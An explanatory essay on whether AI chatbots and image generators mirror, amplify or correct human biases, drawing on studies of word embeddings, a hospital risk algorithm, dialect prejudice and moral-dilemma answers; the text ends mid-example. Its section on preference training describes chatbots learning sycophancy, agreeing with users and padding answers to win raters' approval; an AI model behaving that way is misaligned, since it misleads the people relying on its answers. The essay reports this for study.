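# Whether AI tools reflect human biases or lead users further from accurate knowledge

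## What it means to reflect a bias or to make it worse

Chatbots and image generators are artificial intelligence (AI) tools that produce text or pictures on request. Developers train them on very large collections of text and images, most of them made by people, and the tools produce new material that follows the patterns in those collections. People hold prejudices, make predictable mistakes and leave lopsided records of the world, and the tools pick up some of the same faults. Researchers disagree about whether the tools merely pass human biases along, make them worse, or still leave users better informed than before. Part of the disagreement is about evidence, and part comes from comparing the tools with different things.

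### Bias and random error

A bias in an AI tool is a systematic error or skew in one direction, whereas random errors cancel out over many cases. A bathroom scale that reads two kilograms too high every morning is biased, and averaging a month of readings will not correct it. Averaging would remove most of the error if the scale read a kilogram high on some days and a kilogram low on others. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), likewise describes bias as a systematic distortion, "as distinct from a random error".

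Both kinds of error can occur in one set of judgements. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, briefly showed 50 people arrays of 12 faces and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the arrays were more sad. Scoring "more sad" as 1 and "more happy" as 0, they defined bias as the average answer minus the correct average:

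bias = (C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ) / n − 0.5

Here each C is one answer and n is the number of answers. The participants chose "more sad" about 53% of the time, which gives a bias of 0.03, but 37% of their answers were wrong. So roughly 20 answers in every 100 erred towards sad and 17 towards happy. Most of these errors cancelled, and only the difference of 3 counts as bias. A tool that erred in only 10 cases out of 100, but always towards sad, would have more than three times the participants' bias and far fewer mistakes.

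In everyday speech, "bias" usually suggests unfairness to a group. That is an important kind of bias, but NIST's lexicon entry *bias (statistical)* notes that statistical bias can occur without prejudice or intent to discriminate. The philosopher Thomas Kelly has proposed defining bias as a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness, which covers both uses. Under this definition, a referee who favours one team is biased, but one who makes bad calls at random against both teams is not. A critical review of Kelly's book, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Bias*, describes a referee who always mistakes one kind of foul for another, whichever team is playing. The reviewer would not call this referee biased, although the errors are systematic, and that probably matches ordinary usage. But the wider sense suits a question about accurate knowledge, because a steady error misleads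 anyone who relies on it, whether or not it favours somebody.

### How a chatbot is made, and where human bias gets in

A chatbot is built on a language model, a program that developers train on large amounts of text to continue text. Given the start of a sentence, the model computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of general-purpose AI and its risks, divides the development of such systems into stages, from collecting data to updates after release, and people take part in all of them.

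Bias can first enter a model through its training data, the text, images or labelled examples from which it learns. It can come from what people wrote or from what developers chose to keep; *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the latter data selection bias. Even unfiltered data can misrepresent the world. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) examined nearly 1.4 million online images and videos and found that they present women as younger than men across occupations and social roles, although the US census shows no systematic age difference between men and women in the workforce.

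In pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts what comes next in this material. After a poor prediction, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the model (its weights) to improve similar predictions. The model learns grammar, facts and stereotypes this way, because all of them show up as regularities in which words occur together. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) followed the process through more than 780 saved snapshots of models. It tested which of two sentences differing in a word or so the model rated as more probable, for example one that calls Italy full of lazy people and one that calls it full of diligent people. In one small model, the preference for stereotyped versions rose most sharply within the first 7% of pre-training, as the model was acquiring general language skills. The preference tended to be stronger where the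 stereotyped words occurred together more often in the training text, and later stages changed it only slightly. The models whose whole training the study traced had at most 13 billion weights, which is small compared with commercial chatbots, and the test measured preferences between sentences rather than the answers that users read.

Pre-training produces a model that continues text but does not yet answer questions helpfully. Developers therefore train it further, partly on examples of good answers and partly by preference training, in which the model learns to give answers that human raters, or models imitating them, prefer. In a common version, raters see two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer, a second model learns to predict their picks, and developers adjust the chatbot towards answers that the second model scores highly. The chatbot learns the raters' shared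 tastes along with their good judgement. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traces how features such as length and jargon coincided with human preferences in the ratings, so that scoring models could learn them as shortcuts. Agreeing with the user can also win high ratings, so chatbots can learn to do it, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Where answers can be checked, as in mathematics or code, developers can reward correctness directly, so raters' tastes have less influence.

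Deciding which of raters' preferences are biases requires judgement. *BA-DPO* (2026) presents a method for reducing the influence of these biases. Its users must first specify which features of an answer count as bias and which as quality, because the ratings alone do not show which is which.

Developers then build the model into a product with filters, web access and other software, and again somebody has to decide what a good answer looks like. After release, developers use feedback from users to shape later versions. NIST points out more broadly that much AI bias comes from human and institutional biases, as well as from the data and algorithms.

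The user contributes the prompt, the request that the tool receives. Someone who asks why a policy failed has already decided that it failed. Neutral wording may also matter, though this is harder to show. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) asked four generations of the image generator Stable Diffusion for pictures of 20 occupations, using five wordings that never mentioned gender. The share of men varied between wordings with an average standard deviation of roughly 10 to 13 percentage points. But they had only 20 images per wording for each occupation and model. At that sample size, a generator with an even chance of showing a man would have a standard deviation of about 11 points by chance alone, so a good part of the apparent effect could be random error.

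### What to compare a tool with

If a bias is a departure from something, measuring it requires a baseline to compare the tool's output with. The baseline may be the facts of the world, the training data or people's judgements, and the choice can change the answer a great deal.

Suppose that 60% of managers in an invented country are men. When people there are asked to imagine a manager, they picture a man 75% of the time. An image generator was trained on pictures of managers, 70% of which show men. Over thousands of requests for "a manager", it shows a man 85% of the time. The table compares this generator, and a second one that shows a man 70% of the time, with each baseline.

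| Baseline | Share of men | Generator showing 85% men | Generator showing 70% men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers in the country | 60% | 25 points too many | 10 points too many |
| Training pictures | 70% | 15 points too many | no difference |
| What people imagine | 75% | 10 points too many | 5 points too few |

The first generator exaggerates by 25, 15 or 10 points. All three figures are correct, and three research teams could each publish a different one while agreeing about every picture.

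The second generator matches its training data exactly, but 70% of the managers in its pictures are men, compared with 60% in the world. Anyone who learned about managers only from these pictures would therefore overestimate the share of men by 10 percentage points. A measure that uses the training data as its baseline cannot detect this error. *Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) introduces such a measure and lists among its limits that it treats the correlations in the data as the truth. The generator's pictures are still less skewed toward men than the managers its users imagine.

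Image generators can match, exaggerate or reverse a real gender imbalance. *Gender Disparities in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images of Hospital Leadership* compares three of them with actual US hospitals, where 73% of chief executives are men. DALL-E showed men in all 100 of its pictures of chief executives, Midjourney in 96 and Imagen in 68. Imagen's difference from the real figure could be due to chance. For chief financial officers, 65% of whom are men, Imagen showed men in only 42% of its pictures.

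*Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) applied two of the baselines to an older tool, Google's image search. On a scale from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men), occupations averaged 0.08 in US census data and 0.15 in Google's images. Compared with the public's judgements, the images were only 0.025 more male. The two comparisons cover different sets of categories, so the gaps are not strictly comparable, but the images look much more distorted against the census than against public opinion.

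Choosing the right baseline takes work. Gupta and Brown compared pictures of "a cleaner" with a workforce that is 46% female, but that figure averages janitors (about 29% women) with maids and housekeepers (about 89%). Training data pose a similar problem. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, found women in 25% of the training images for "engineer", but in only 10% of those whose captions, like the prompts, didn't mention gender. Some studies also test for an even split between men and women, as Contreras (2025) does alongside a comparison with labour statistics in *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*. An even split is a norm for how pictures ought to look, and people may have good reasons to want it. But in the invented country, a generator that met it would understate the share of men among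 managers by 10 points.

### Skew, exaggeration and belief

Arguments about AI bias often mix up three questions that need separate answers: whether the output is skewed, whether it is more skewed than its source, and whether the user ends up believing something less accurate.

Comparing a model's output with the facts is enough to show a skew. *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that, in US survey data, marijuana use is about 4 percentage points lower among members of minorities than among the majority, after adjustment for sex, age, education and income. The language model Gemma 3 27B encoded the opposite pattern. This shows that the model was wrong about the world, but not whether it exaggerated a stereotype in its training text, copied it faithfully or softened it.

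To tell whether a model reflects a bias or makes it worse, researchers need the training data or a good substitute, and they often have neither. Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) point out in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* that nearly all the research they review was done outside the major AI companies, without access to training data or the models' inner workings.

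A user's final belief depends on their starting belief. Suppose a person in the invented country thinks 75% of managers are men, and moves halfway towards whatever a generator shows. The generator that shows 85% men moves this person's estimate to 80%, and the error grows from 15 points to 20. The one that shows 70% moves it to 72.5%, and the error shrinks to 12.5 points, although that generator is skewed too. A person who started at 95% would get closer to the truth even with the generator that shows 85%. A person who ignores the pictures would keep their original belief with either generator.

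Only studies of people can show which of these cases is common. In an experiment with 423 participants, Guilbeault and colleagues had some search Google for images of occupations and others for news text about them, while a control group searched for unrelated things such as apples. Those who had searched for images then associated the occupations more strongly with one gender, by 0.06 on average, so the images evidently changed their beliefs. But some occupations really are almost entirely male or female, so a stronger association is not always less accurate, and the increase alone does not show that participants knew less than before.

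### The three views

According to the mirror view, AI tools reproduce biases already present in people and their records. People who hold this view think the remedy is to clean the data and change the society that produced it.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues defend the amplifier view, that AI tools exaggerate human biases, add others and leave users further from the truth. On this view, cleaner data would help but would not be enough, because training and use also do damage.

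According to the corrective view, the tools have biases but, on balance, still bring users closer to accurate beliefs than the website, acquaintance or unaided guess they would otherwise rely on.

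## The view that AI tools mirror the people and records behind them

The case for the mirror view starts with the fact that language models learn from text people wrote. If a model's output links nurses with women, the link most likely came from that text. The best-known evidence predates today's chatbots. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) showed that a simple statistical summary of web text contained the same associations that psychologists had measured in people.

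### How words become vectors

The study used a word embedding, which represents each word as a list of numbers called a vector. An algorithm named GloVe counted how often words appeared within a ten-word window of each other in 840 billion words of web text, then compressed the counts into 300 numbers for each word. Words that tend to appear near the same words get similar vectors. "Doctor" and "surgeon" tend to appear near "hospital" and "patient", so their vectors point in nearly the same direction, even if the two words seldom appear together. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Today's language models also turn words into vectors, but they adjust them to the surrounding sentence, so the 2017 results do not directly describe current chatbots.

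Psychologists measure people's associations with the Implicit Association Test, in which participants sort words as fast as they can. Most people are quicker when flowers go with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones than when the pairing is reversed. Caliskan and colleagues built a counterpart for vectors, the Word Embedding Association Test, with similarity in place of speed. Each word w gets a score:

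s(w) = average similarity of w to the pleasant words − average similarity of w to the unpleasant words

The effect size then compares two groups of words:

d = (average s of the flowers − average s of the insects) / standard deviation of s over all the words

Here is an example with four words and invented similarities.

| Word | Similarity to pleasant words | Similarity to unpleasant words | Score s |
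|---|---|---|---|
| rose | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| tulip | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| moth | 0.18 | 0.20 | −0.02 |
| wasp | 0.10 | 0.24 | −0.14 |

The flowers average 0.08 and the insects −0.08, a difference of 0.16. The standard deviation of the four scores is 0.10, so d is 1.6. To see whether chance could explain the difference, the researcher divides the same words into two equal groups in every possible way and counts how often the difference is at least as large. Four words allow only six divisions, so the real one would show the largest difference one time in six by chance. Caliskan and colleagues used 25 flowers and 25 insects, and chance would produce their result less than once in ten million times.

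### Prejudices and facts in the same numbers

They tested eight associations that psychologists had already documented in people, and found all eight in the vectors. The table shows six of them.

| Association | Effect size in people | Effect size in vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers more pleasant than insects | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| Musical instruments more pleasant than weapons | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| European American names more pleasant than African American names | 1.17 | 1.41 |
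| Young people's names more pleasant than old people's names | 1.42 | 1.21 |
| Male names with career, female names with family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Male words with science, female words with the arts | 1.47 | 1.24 |

Caliskan and colleagues warn that the 1.81 for careers is not directly comparable with the 0.72 in people, because the "subjects" of their test are words, not people. The higher figure therefore doesn't establish that the machine exaggerates a human bias. *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) argues that the vector test mixes biases people hold openly with ones they hold without noticing, so it cannot be used to tell them apart. This is less of a problem for the mirror view than for psychologists, since both kinds of bias come from people.

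Some of these associations matter outside the laboratory. In an earlier field experiment, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers nearly 5,000 CVs that differed only in the candidates' names. Candidates with European American names were 50% more likely to get an interview than those with African American names. When Caliskan and colleagues tested names from that experiment, the European American names were again closer to pleasant words.

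The vectors also contained much accurate information. Across 50 occupations, the strength of a word's association with women had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in the job, according to US labour statistics for 2015. For first names that both men and women use, the correlation with census figures was 0.84. A correlation of 0.90 means that the vectors put the occupations in very nearly the right order, but the gaps between them could still be the wrong size, because vectors that doubled every gap would have correlated just as well. The study is therefore strong evidence that ordinary text carries these associations, but much weaker evidence that the vectors reproduced their relative sizes accurately.

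It also doesn't prove that every such system must absorb human bias. The draft's title included the word "necessarily", as did Narayanan's announcement of it for Princeton CITP, *Language necessarily contains human biases*, but the published title does not. The team did find similar associations in a different embedding trained on Google News, so the result was not specific to one algorithm. Recent language models also show signs of inheriting human bias. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found that human forecasters' errors before ChatGPT already resembled the models' errors across five subject areas, though that is a very small number of areas.

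The arithmetic does not distinguish prejudices from facts, because both appear as similarities between vectors. "Nurse" lies near "woman" partly because most nurses are women, while an African American name lies near unpleasant words because of how people have written about African Americans. Whether an association does harm depends on its use. In a 2016 draft of the paper, Caliskan and colleagues note that gender stereotypes about occupations would be bad in a program that assesses job applicants, but useful in one that works out from old job advertisements whether men or women did the work.

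The draft also shows how a fact can lead to an error. Turkish has a single pronoun for "he" and "she", and Google Translate at the time turned two sentences with this pronoun into "He is a doctor" and "She is a nurse". The translations reflected a roughly accurate statistic about occupations, but the original sentences gave no grounds for guessing either person's gender.

### An accurate prediction of the wrong thing

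Records can mislead even when every entry in them is correct. US health systems use software to identify patients with complex needs for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used tool with the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The software gave each patient a risk score. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically, and doctors received a prompt to consider those above the 55th.

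At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, anaemia and kidney failure than White patients with the same score. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

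The software did not use race. It used a year of insurance claims to predict the next year's medical costs, and did so about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients' care cost $5,147 and White patients' care cost $4,995. But among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including the obstacles poor patients face in getting care, lower trust in the health system, and the way doctors perceive Black patients.

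If two patients are equally ill but one receives $1,801 less care because she has trouble getting to a clinic, even a program that predicts spending perfectly will give her a lower score. A hospital that treats the score as a measure of need will then give her lower priority. The software had almost no bias as a predictor of spending but a large bias as a measure of illness.

This case fits the mirror view very well. The spending records resulted from unequal care, people at the manufacturer chose to have the software predict cost, and both affected its results in the hospital.

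### The user's words come back too

A chatbot's user adds more human material with every message. In *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship*, Fabes, Martin and colleagues (2026) explain that the model computes each reply anew from the text supplied to it, which can include the conversation so far, stored notes about the user and the developer's instructions. The model's weights stay the same throughout, so anything in a reply that seems tailored to the user depends on that text.

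Researchers have traced part of the mechanism to circuits called induction heads. When a word from earlier in the conversation comes up again, these circuits make whatever followed it the first time more likely to come next. If a user has written about "the tariff disaster", "disaster" becomes more likely to follow "tariff" in the reply. Removing these circuits from small models took away most of their ability to pick up patterns from a conversation.

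When people answer a loaded question such as "Why did the policy fail?", they mostly give reasons for the failure, and a program trained to continue human text will tend to do the same. On the mirror view, the resulting one-sidedness is entirely human, because the user supplied the premise and earlier writers supplied the reasons. Experiments can measure how strongly current chatbots follow a user's wording, but holders of this view can treat even a strong effect as another reflection of human bias.

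### Vallor's imperfect mirror

The philosopher Shannon Vallor developed the metaphor at length in her book *The AI Mirror* (2024). She thinks the reflection is distorted. The review *Shannon Vallor’s The AI Mirror* quotes her as writing that mirrors also "magnify, occlude, and distort what is captured in their frame". She contrasts a language model with Echo, the nymph in Greek myth who could only repeat the last words she had heard, because a model returns a statistical variation on the words of "untold millions". This complicates the argument about users' wording, since most of an answer's content comes from other people even though the question may steer it.

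Those millions are a lopsided sample. In *The AI Mirror* (2024), an interview in Nonprofit Quarterly, Vallor compares training data to the light that reaches a mirror. The data contain too much from men, English speakers, the Global North and people who got online early, and omit billions of others. Developers then choose what an algorithm magnifies or leaves out, much as a manufacturer chooses a mirror's glass and coating. Smith and Bakiner (2025), in a review of Vallor's book that is also titled *The AI Mirror*, stress that users may take the experience of a limited group for an objective picture.

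Vallor's position therefore overlaps with the amplifier view. She says in the interview that the hospital software reproduced a bias "and made it worse", because many hospitals were using it. Wide use does spread a bias to more decisions. But Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with patients' health, not with the choices of hospitals that selected patients without software, so their study cannot show whether the scores were more skewed than unaided choices would have been.

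She stays close to the mirror view because she thinks the content comes from patterns in human data and the choices of the people who built the system, not from a mind with its own opinions. She applies the metaphor only to tools trained on human speech, images and decisions, which excludes AlphaFold, a tool that predicts the shapes of proteins. Her argument supports the claim that the biases have human sources, but not the stronger claim that the tools reproduce those biases at their original strength.

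### What to do if the view is right

The most direct remedy is to change what a tool learns from, and in the hospital case it worked well. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new predictors on the same patients. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the tool predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable costs, such as emergency visits, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Predicting a combination of health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

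Deleting sensitive information would not have helped here, because the software never had patients' race. Vallor describes a similar failure at Amazon, where an experimental hiring program marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", although nobody had given it the applicants' gender.

General text is harder to clean than a hospital's records. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) develops a method for finding the sources of a bias in the training text, which could help developers decide what to remove. In their draft, Caliskan and colleagues also recommend choosing text with as little prejudice as possible, but they doubt that anyone can remove prejudice from the vectors afterwards without losing accurate information too. People also disagree about what counts as prejudice, and their views change. Caliskan's team gives the example of the stigma attached to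 mental illness compared with physical illness, which they also found in the vectors, and asks who should decide whether to correct it. Not everyone who traces the bias to human text thinks the text needs sanitising. In Princeton Engineering's *Biased bots*, Narayanan prefers to accept that biases are part of language and to set explicit rules for what a system may do with them.

Cleaning the data cannot remove a true association without making the tool less accurate. If most nurses are women, only a change in who becomes a nurse will alter that. People who hold the mirror view therefore also want to reform the society the data describe. For instance, closing the gap in health spending would have made cost a better guide to illness without any change to the software.

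Stanford News describes a project that used embeddings of newspapers and books to track stereotypes about women and ethnic groups decade by decade from 1900. The associations in the text shifted along with changes in the population and the workforce. But a model trained on many decades of text at once learns the old associations as well as the new ones. The essay *AI & relationships* quotes Vallor's summary of researcher Abeba Birhane's argument that such systems are "profoundly conservative seers".

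The Stanford project also shows how biased models can be used to study people. Caliskan and colleagues suggest that psychologists could test for a suspected association in text before recruiting participants, or study historical populations that can no longer be tested directly. *Based on billions of words on the internet people men* applied the approach to more than 630 billion words and found that the concept "person" was more similar to "man" than to "woman". The method might even help explain where prejudice comes from, because if a simple algorithm can pick up a stereotype from word patterns alone, perhaps children can too. Caliskan and colleagues want researchers to check this possibility before turning to more complex explanations.

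Vallor sees some value in AI tools displaying human biases, because they make the scale of racism, sexism and other biases "impossible to deny or minimize with a straight face". As Smith and Bakiner point out, she contrasts Narcissus, who admired his reflection in the water, with Prudentia, the Roman figure of practical wisdom, who held a mirror to examine herself. People who use AI tools for self-examination have to allow for the lopsided sample, though, since a model of web text reflects the people who wrote on the web.

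### Whether reflecting people is an excuse

The hospital case shows why "it only reflects us" is a poor defence of AI tools. The software copied its records accurately and still placed sick people below healthier ones. The gap in old spending data could keep people out of a care programme only because the software turned it into a score and hospitals acted on that score.

Copying a bias into software can also make it harder to remove. Caliskan and colleagues warn in their draft that developers often switch off a system's learning when they release it, so an imperfect procedure may run for years without anyone re-examining it. Children also absorb prejudices from language, but parents and teachers tell them that prejudice is wrong.

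Human supervision did little to help in the hospital. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from those with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Picking those with the most predicted chronic conditions would have given 26.9%.

Holders of the mirror view can accept all of this, because explaining where a bias comes from does not excuse the harm it causes. If anything, the explanation makes it clearer who is responsible, since people chose the data and the target and decided to rely on the score. Holders of this view can add that a biased program is sometimes easier to correct than the people it learned from. Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault because they could see the software's inputs, target and scores, and a new target removed most of it. Nobody can make a comparable adjustment to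 the countless decisions by doctors, patients and insurers that produced the spending gap.

This reply is weaker for commercial chatbots because outsiders can rarely inspect their training data. It also applies only to bias that a tool has copied, and this is where Marin-Llobet and colleagues disagree with the mirror view.

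## The view that AI tools distort more than the people they learned from

In a July 2026 commentary, Marin-Llobet and colleagues agree that language models learned many of their prejudices from people, but dispute that cleaner training data would therefore solve the problem. They argue that the models' biases are typically stronger than those of the data and the people behind it, that some biases have no counterpart in the data, and that many are growing with each generation of models. They also cite a hiring experiment to argue that people who work with a biased tool tend to adopt its preferences.

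The short commentary reports no new experiments, so its case depends on the studies it cites. Some of these compared models with people, which is the only way to show that a model is more biased than people are. Others compared models with a neutral standard, such as an even split.

### Models that reject a stereotype and then apply it

Chatbots rarely endorse a racist or sexist statement when asked about it directly. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024 preprint; later published in PNAS, 2025), Bai, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4 several standard bias tests and found almost no bias. For example, when a question did not give enough information to choose between two people, GPT-4 correctly pointed this out 98% of the time.

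They then adapted the Implicit Association Test for chatbots. The prompt lists words in random order and asks the model to write one of two names, such as Julia or Ben, after each word. If half the words concern home and half concern work, the score is:

bias = share of Julia's words that concern home + share of Ben's words that concern work − 1

A score of 0 means no association, and 1 means that the model paired every word with the stereotypical name. In a typical answer, GPT-4 divided 14 school subjects between "girl" and "boy". Five of the seven subjects it assigned to "girl" were humanities, and five of the seven it assigned to "boy" were sciences, so the score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. In another answer, it paired all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant words with "black", for a score of 1.

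To test for bias in decisions, the researchers had models write short profiles of two people and then divide two roles between them. GPT-4 tended to put Ben in charge of a workshop on management and Julia in charge of one on weddings. An unbiased model would make the stereotyped choice half the time. Across eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, the team found biases on 19 of 21 topics in each test. Most of these put the marginalised group at a disadvantage, but the models favoured gay candidates. When GPT-4 did both tasks in one prompt, each one-point increase in the association score went with 2.7 times the odds of a discriminatory decision.

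A medical study, *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (2026), used the same kind of choice. In one case, ChatGPT-4o had to compare a Black patient and a White patient for "adherence", with no evidence about how either had behaved. Across all topics, about 66% of valid decisions followed a discriminatory pattern, compared with 50% for an unbiased model.

GPT-4 was considerably less biased when Bai and colleagues asked it about one person at a time instead of making it choose between two. When asked whether female students should study science, it answered yes 91% of the time. A forced choice can make a weak association look strong. If a model assigns only a slightly higher probability to pairing "lovely" with "white" than with "black", it may still write "white" nearly every time.

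These results are good evidence that passing a test of stated opinions does not make a model safe for choosing between job applicants. They cannot show that models are more prejudiced than people, because the study had no human participants. Bai and colleagues also warn against comparing their scores directly with the human test, which measures reaction times. They still say that GPT-4 linked "black" with unpleasant words more consistently than people do, which is hard to reconcile with their warning.

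### Prejudice about a dialect

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) make a stronger claim about people in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They gave language models short texts, mostly tweets, in African American English or Standardized American English, without mentioning race. One tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up", and its counterpart began "I am so happy when I wake up". After each text, the prompt continued with words such as "a person who says this tends to be", and the researchers recorded the probability the model assigned to adjectives such as "intelligent" and "lazy". They used 2,019 tweets with translations into the other dialect, and unpaired tweets in each dialect, to test 12 versions of five models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

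The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a single text, they convicted 68.7% of the defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of the others. In a murder case where the sentence was either life or death, they sentenced 27.7% of the defendants who used African American English to death, compared with 22.8% of the others. Further tests with Appalachian English and garbled text suggested that a general bias against non-standard writing did not explain these results.

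For a human baseline, Hofmann and colleagues used surveys going back to 1933 in which Americans picked the five adjectives that best described African Americans. On a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive), the adjectives that the models linked most strongly with the dialect scored lower than those from any of the surveys. This is probably the most striking result behind the amplifier view, but it compares people's responses to the name of a group with models' responses to a dialect. When the researchers gave the models the name of the group instead, four of the five produced more positive stereotypes than any survey had recorded.

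A fair test of amplification would ask people to describe the writers of the same tweets. People do hold prejudices about the dialect. In an earlier experiment, listeners judged a man giving an alibi to be more criminal and less trustworthy when he spoke African American English. But nobody measured those judgements on the scale used for the models, and no human jurors decided the imaginary trials. The study also doesn't measure how strong the prejudice is in the training text. Hofmann and colleagues think the models' prejudice came from that text, since the web contains plenty of mockery of the dialect, so they side with the mirror view about its origin.

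Hofmann and colleagues' results on preference training are also more limited than the commentary suggests. Marin-Llobet and colleagues write that training models to match human preferences may help spread bias. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which had no training on human feedback, with GPT-3.5, which did. The average rating of the models' stereotypes about African Americans, when the group was named, rose from 0.22 to 1.05. The rating of the stereotypes linked to the dialect went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change that could be due to chance. So human feedback made the models sound less prejudiced but left the hidden prejudice about the same. That is a good reason not to trust the polite answers, but it does not show that the training made the prejudice worse.

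### Moral advice from models and from people

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) provides the best comparison with humans. People and four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) responded to the same dilemmas. The first study had 285 participants from a representative US sample and 22 dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work or save water in a drought. Two further studies, with 474 and 491 participants, reworded the dilemmas and added everyday ones from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly.

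People tend to judge harm through action more harshly than equal harm through inaction, which psychologists call omission bias. The models showed this bias more strongly. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives an example from the questions about helping others. People chose to help about half the time, whether helping required action or only carrying on as before. The models also chose to help about half the time when it required action, but they did so in 99.25% of cases when it didn't.

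The models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. For example, a chatbot might say "no" when asked whether you should leave a meeting to help your roommate, then contradict itself by saying "no" when asked whether you should stay. On the Reddit dilemmas, this bias averaged 4.6 percentage points in people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points in the models, or roughly two to seven times as much. These results support the claim that a model can be more biased than people, at least for these models and dilemmas.

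To look for the cause, researchers in the last study compared three versions of Llama 3.1: one with pre-training only, one further trained as a chatbot, and one further trained on data from psychology experiments (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). Only the chatbot version showed strong omission and yes–no biases. Since all three had the same pre-training, cleaner web text would probably not have prevented these biases.

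The chatbot's "no" answers to both versions of a question are a serious problem for the simplest version of the view that AI tools mirror human biases, because the human participants seldom answered that way. Chatbot training also depends on human judgements, and raters may well have liked cautious answers. But liking caution is different from saying "no" both times, so the chatbot may have picked up a habit from people's ratings that those people do not have.

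*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that models lean towards answering "no", whether or not "no" meant disagreement. But Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, points out that a yes–no question mixes up the verdict, the word "yes" or "no", and the order of the options. The study separated these by varying the wording, order and labels across 1.35 million trials on ten newer models.

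On Huang's scale, −1 means a model answers "no" to both versions every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 without a reasoning step. The word "no" accounted for 0.70 of this and its position as the last option for 0.21, while the model showed hardly any preference for rejecting what the question proposed. With reasoning switched on, its score moved 0.70 closer to zero. GPT-5.6-Luna's score of −0.08 suggested almost no bias, but when neutral labels such as A and B replaced "yes" and "no", it leaned towards approving the proposal by 0.42, whatever was proposed.

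Huang also had models give their decisions in free text, which separate models from two families then classified. The classifiers agreed 99.3% of the time and never assigned opposite decisions to the same answer. The decisions also closely matched those from a separate test with rating scales. Much of the yes–no bias therefore seems to come from the question format. Someone who asks for advice in ordinary prose will probably see less of it than a company that has a model approve or reject thousands of cases with one word. Huang did not test whether people would do better on the same questions, and did not retest omission bias.

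### Biases without an obvious source in the data

Cleaning the training data cannot remove a bias that did not come from it. Marin-Llobet and colleagues give two examples of such biases in their commentary. One is that language models prefer text written by language models to text written by people, which Walter Laurito and colleagues reported in PNAS in 2025. Marin-Llobet and colleagues call this preference "unlikely to be traceable to AI training data".

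That is plausible for web text from before chatbots, but preference training is another way a model could come to favor model-written text. A model trained to write answers that raters like might judge other texts by the same standard, which model-written text would tend to meet. This preference is a bias only if the model-written text is no better, so the natural baseline is what people choose when they read the same pairs. The commentary cites a related study with a human comparison, in which models rated their own writing above that of other models even when human annotators judged the texts equally good.

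The other example is *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), in which models assigned tasks to members of invented demographic groups that did not differ in ability. The models still came to sort the groups into different tasks. According to Wu and colleagues, the models' assignments were less fair than those made by human participants, and newer and larger models were worse. The study therefore has both a human baseline and a factual one, which is the groups' equal ability.

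Trial and error alone can produce such a prejudice. Suppose an employer fills the same job again and again from two groups, the Greens and the Blues. Members of both groups succeed 80% of the time, but she does not know this and starts by expecting 50% from each. After every hire she updates her estimate for that group:

estimate = (successes + 1) / (hires + 2)

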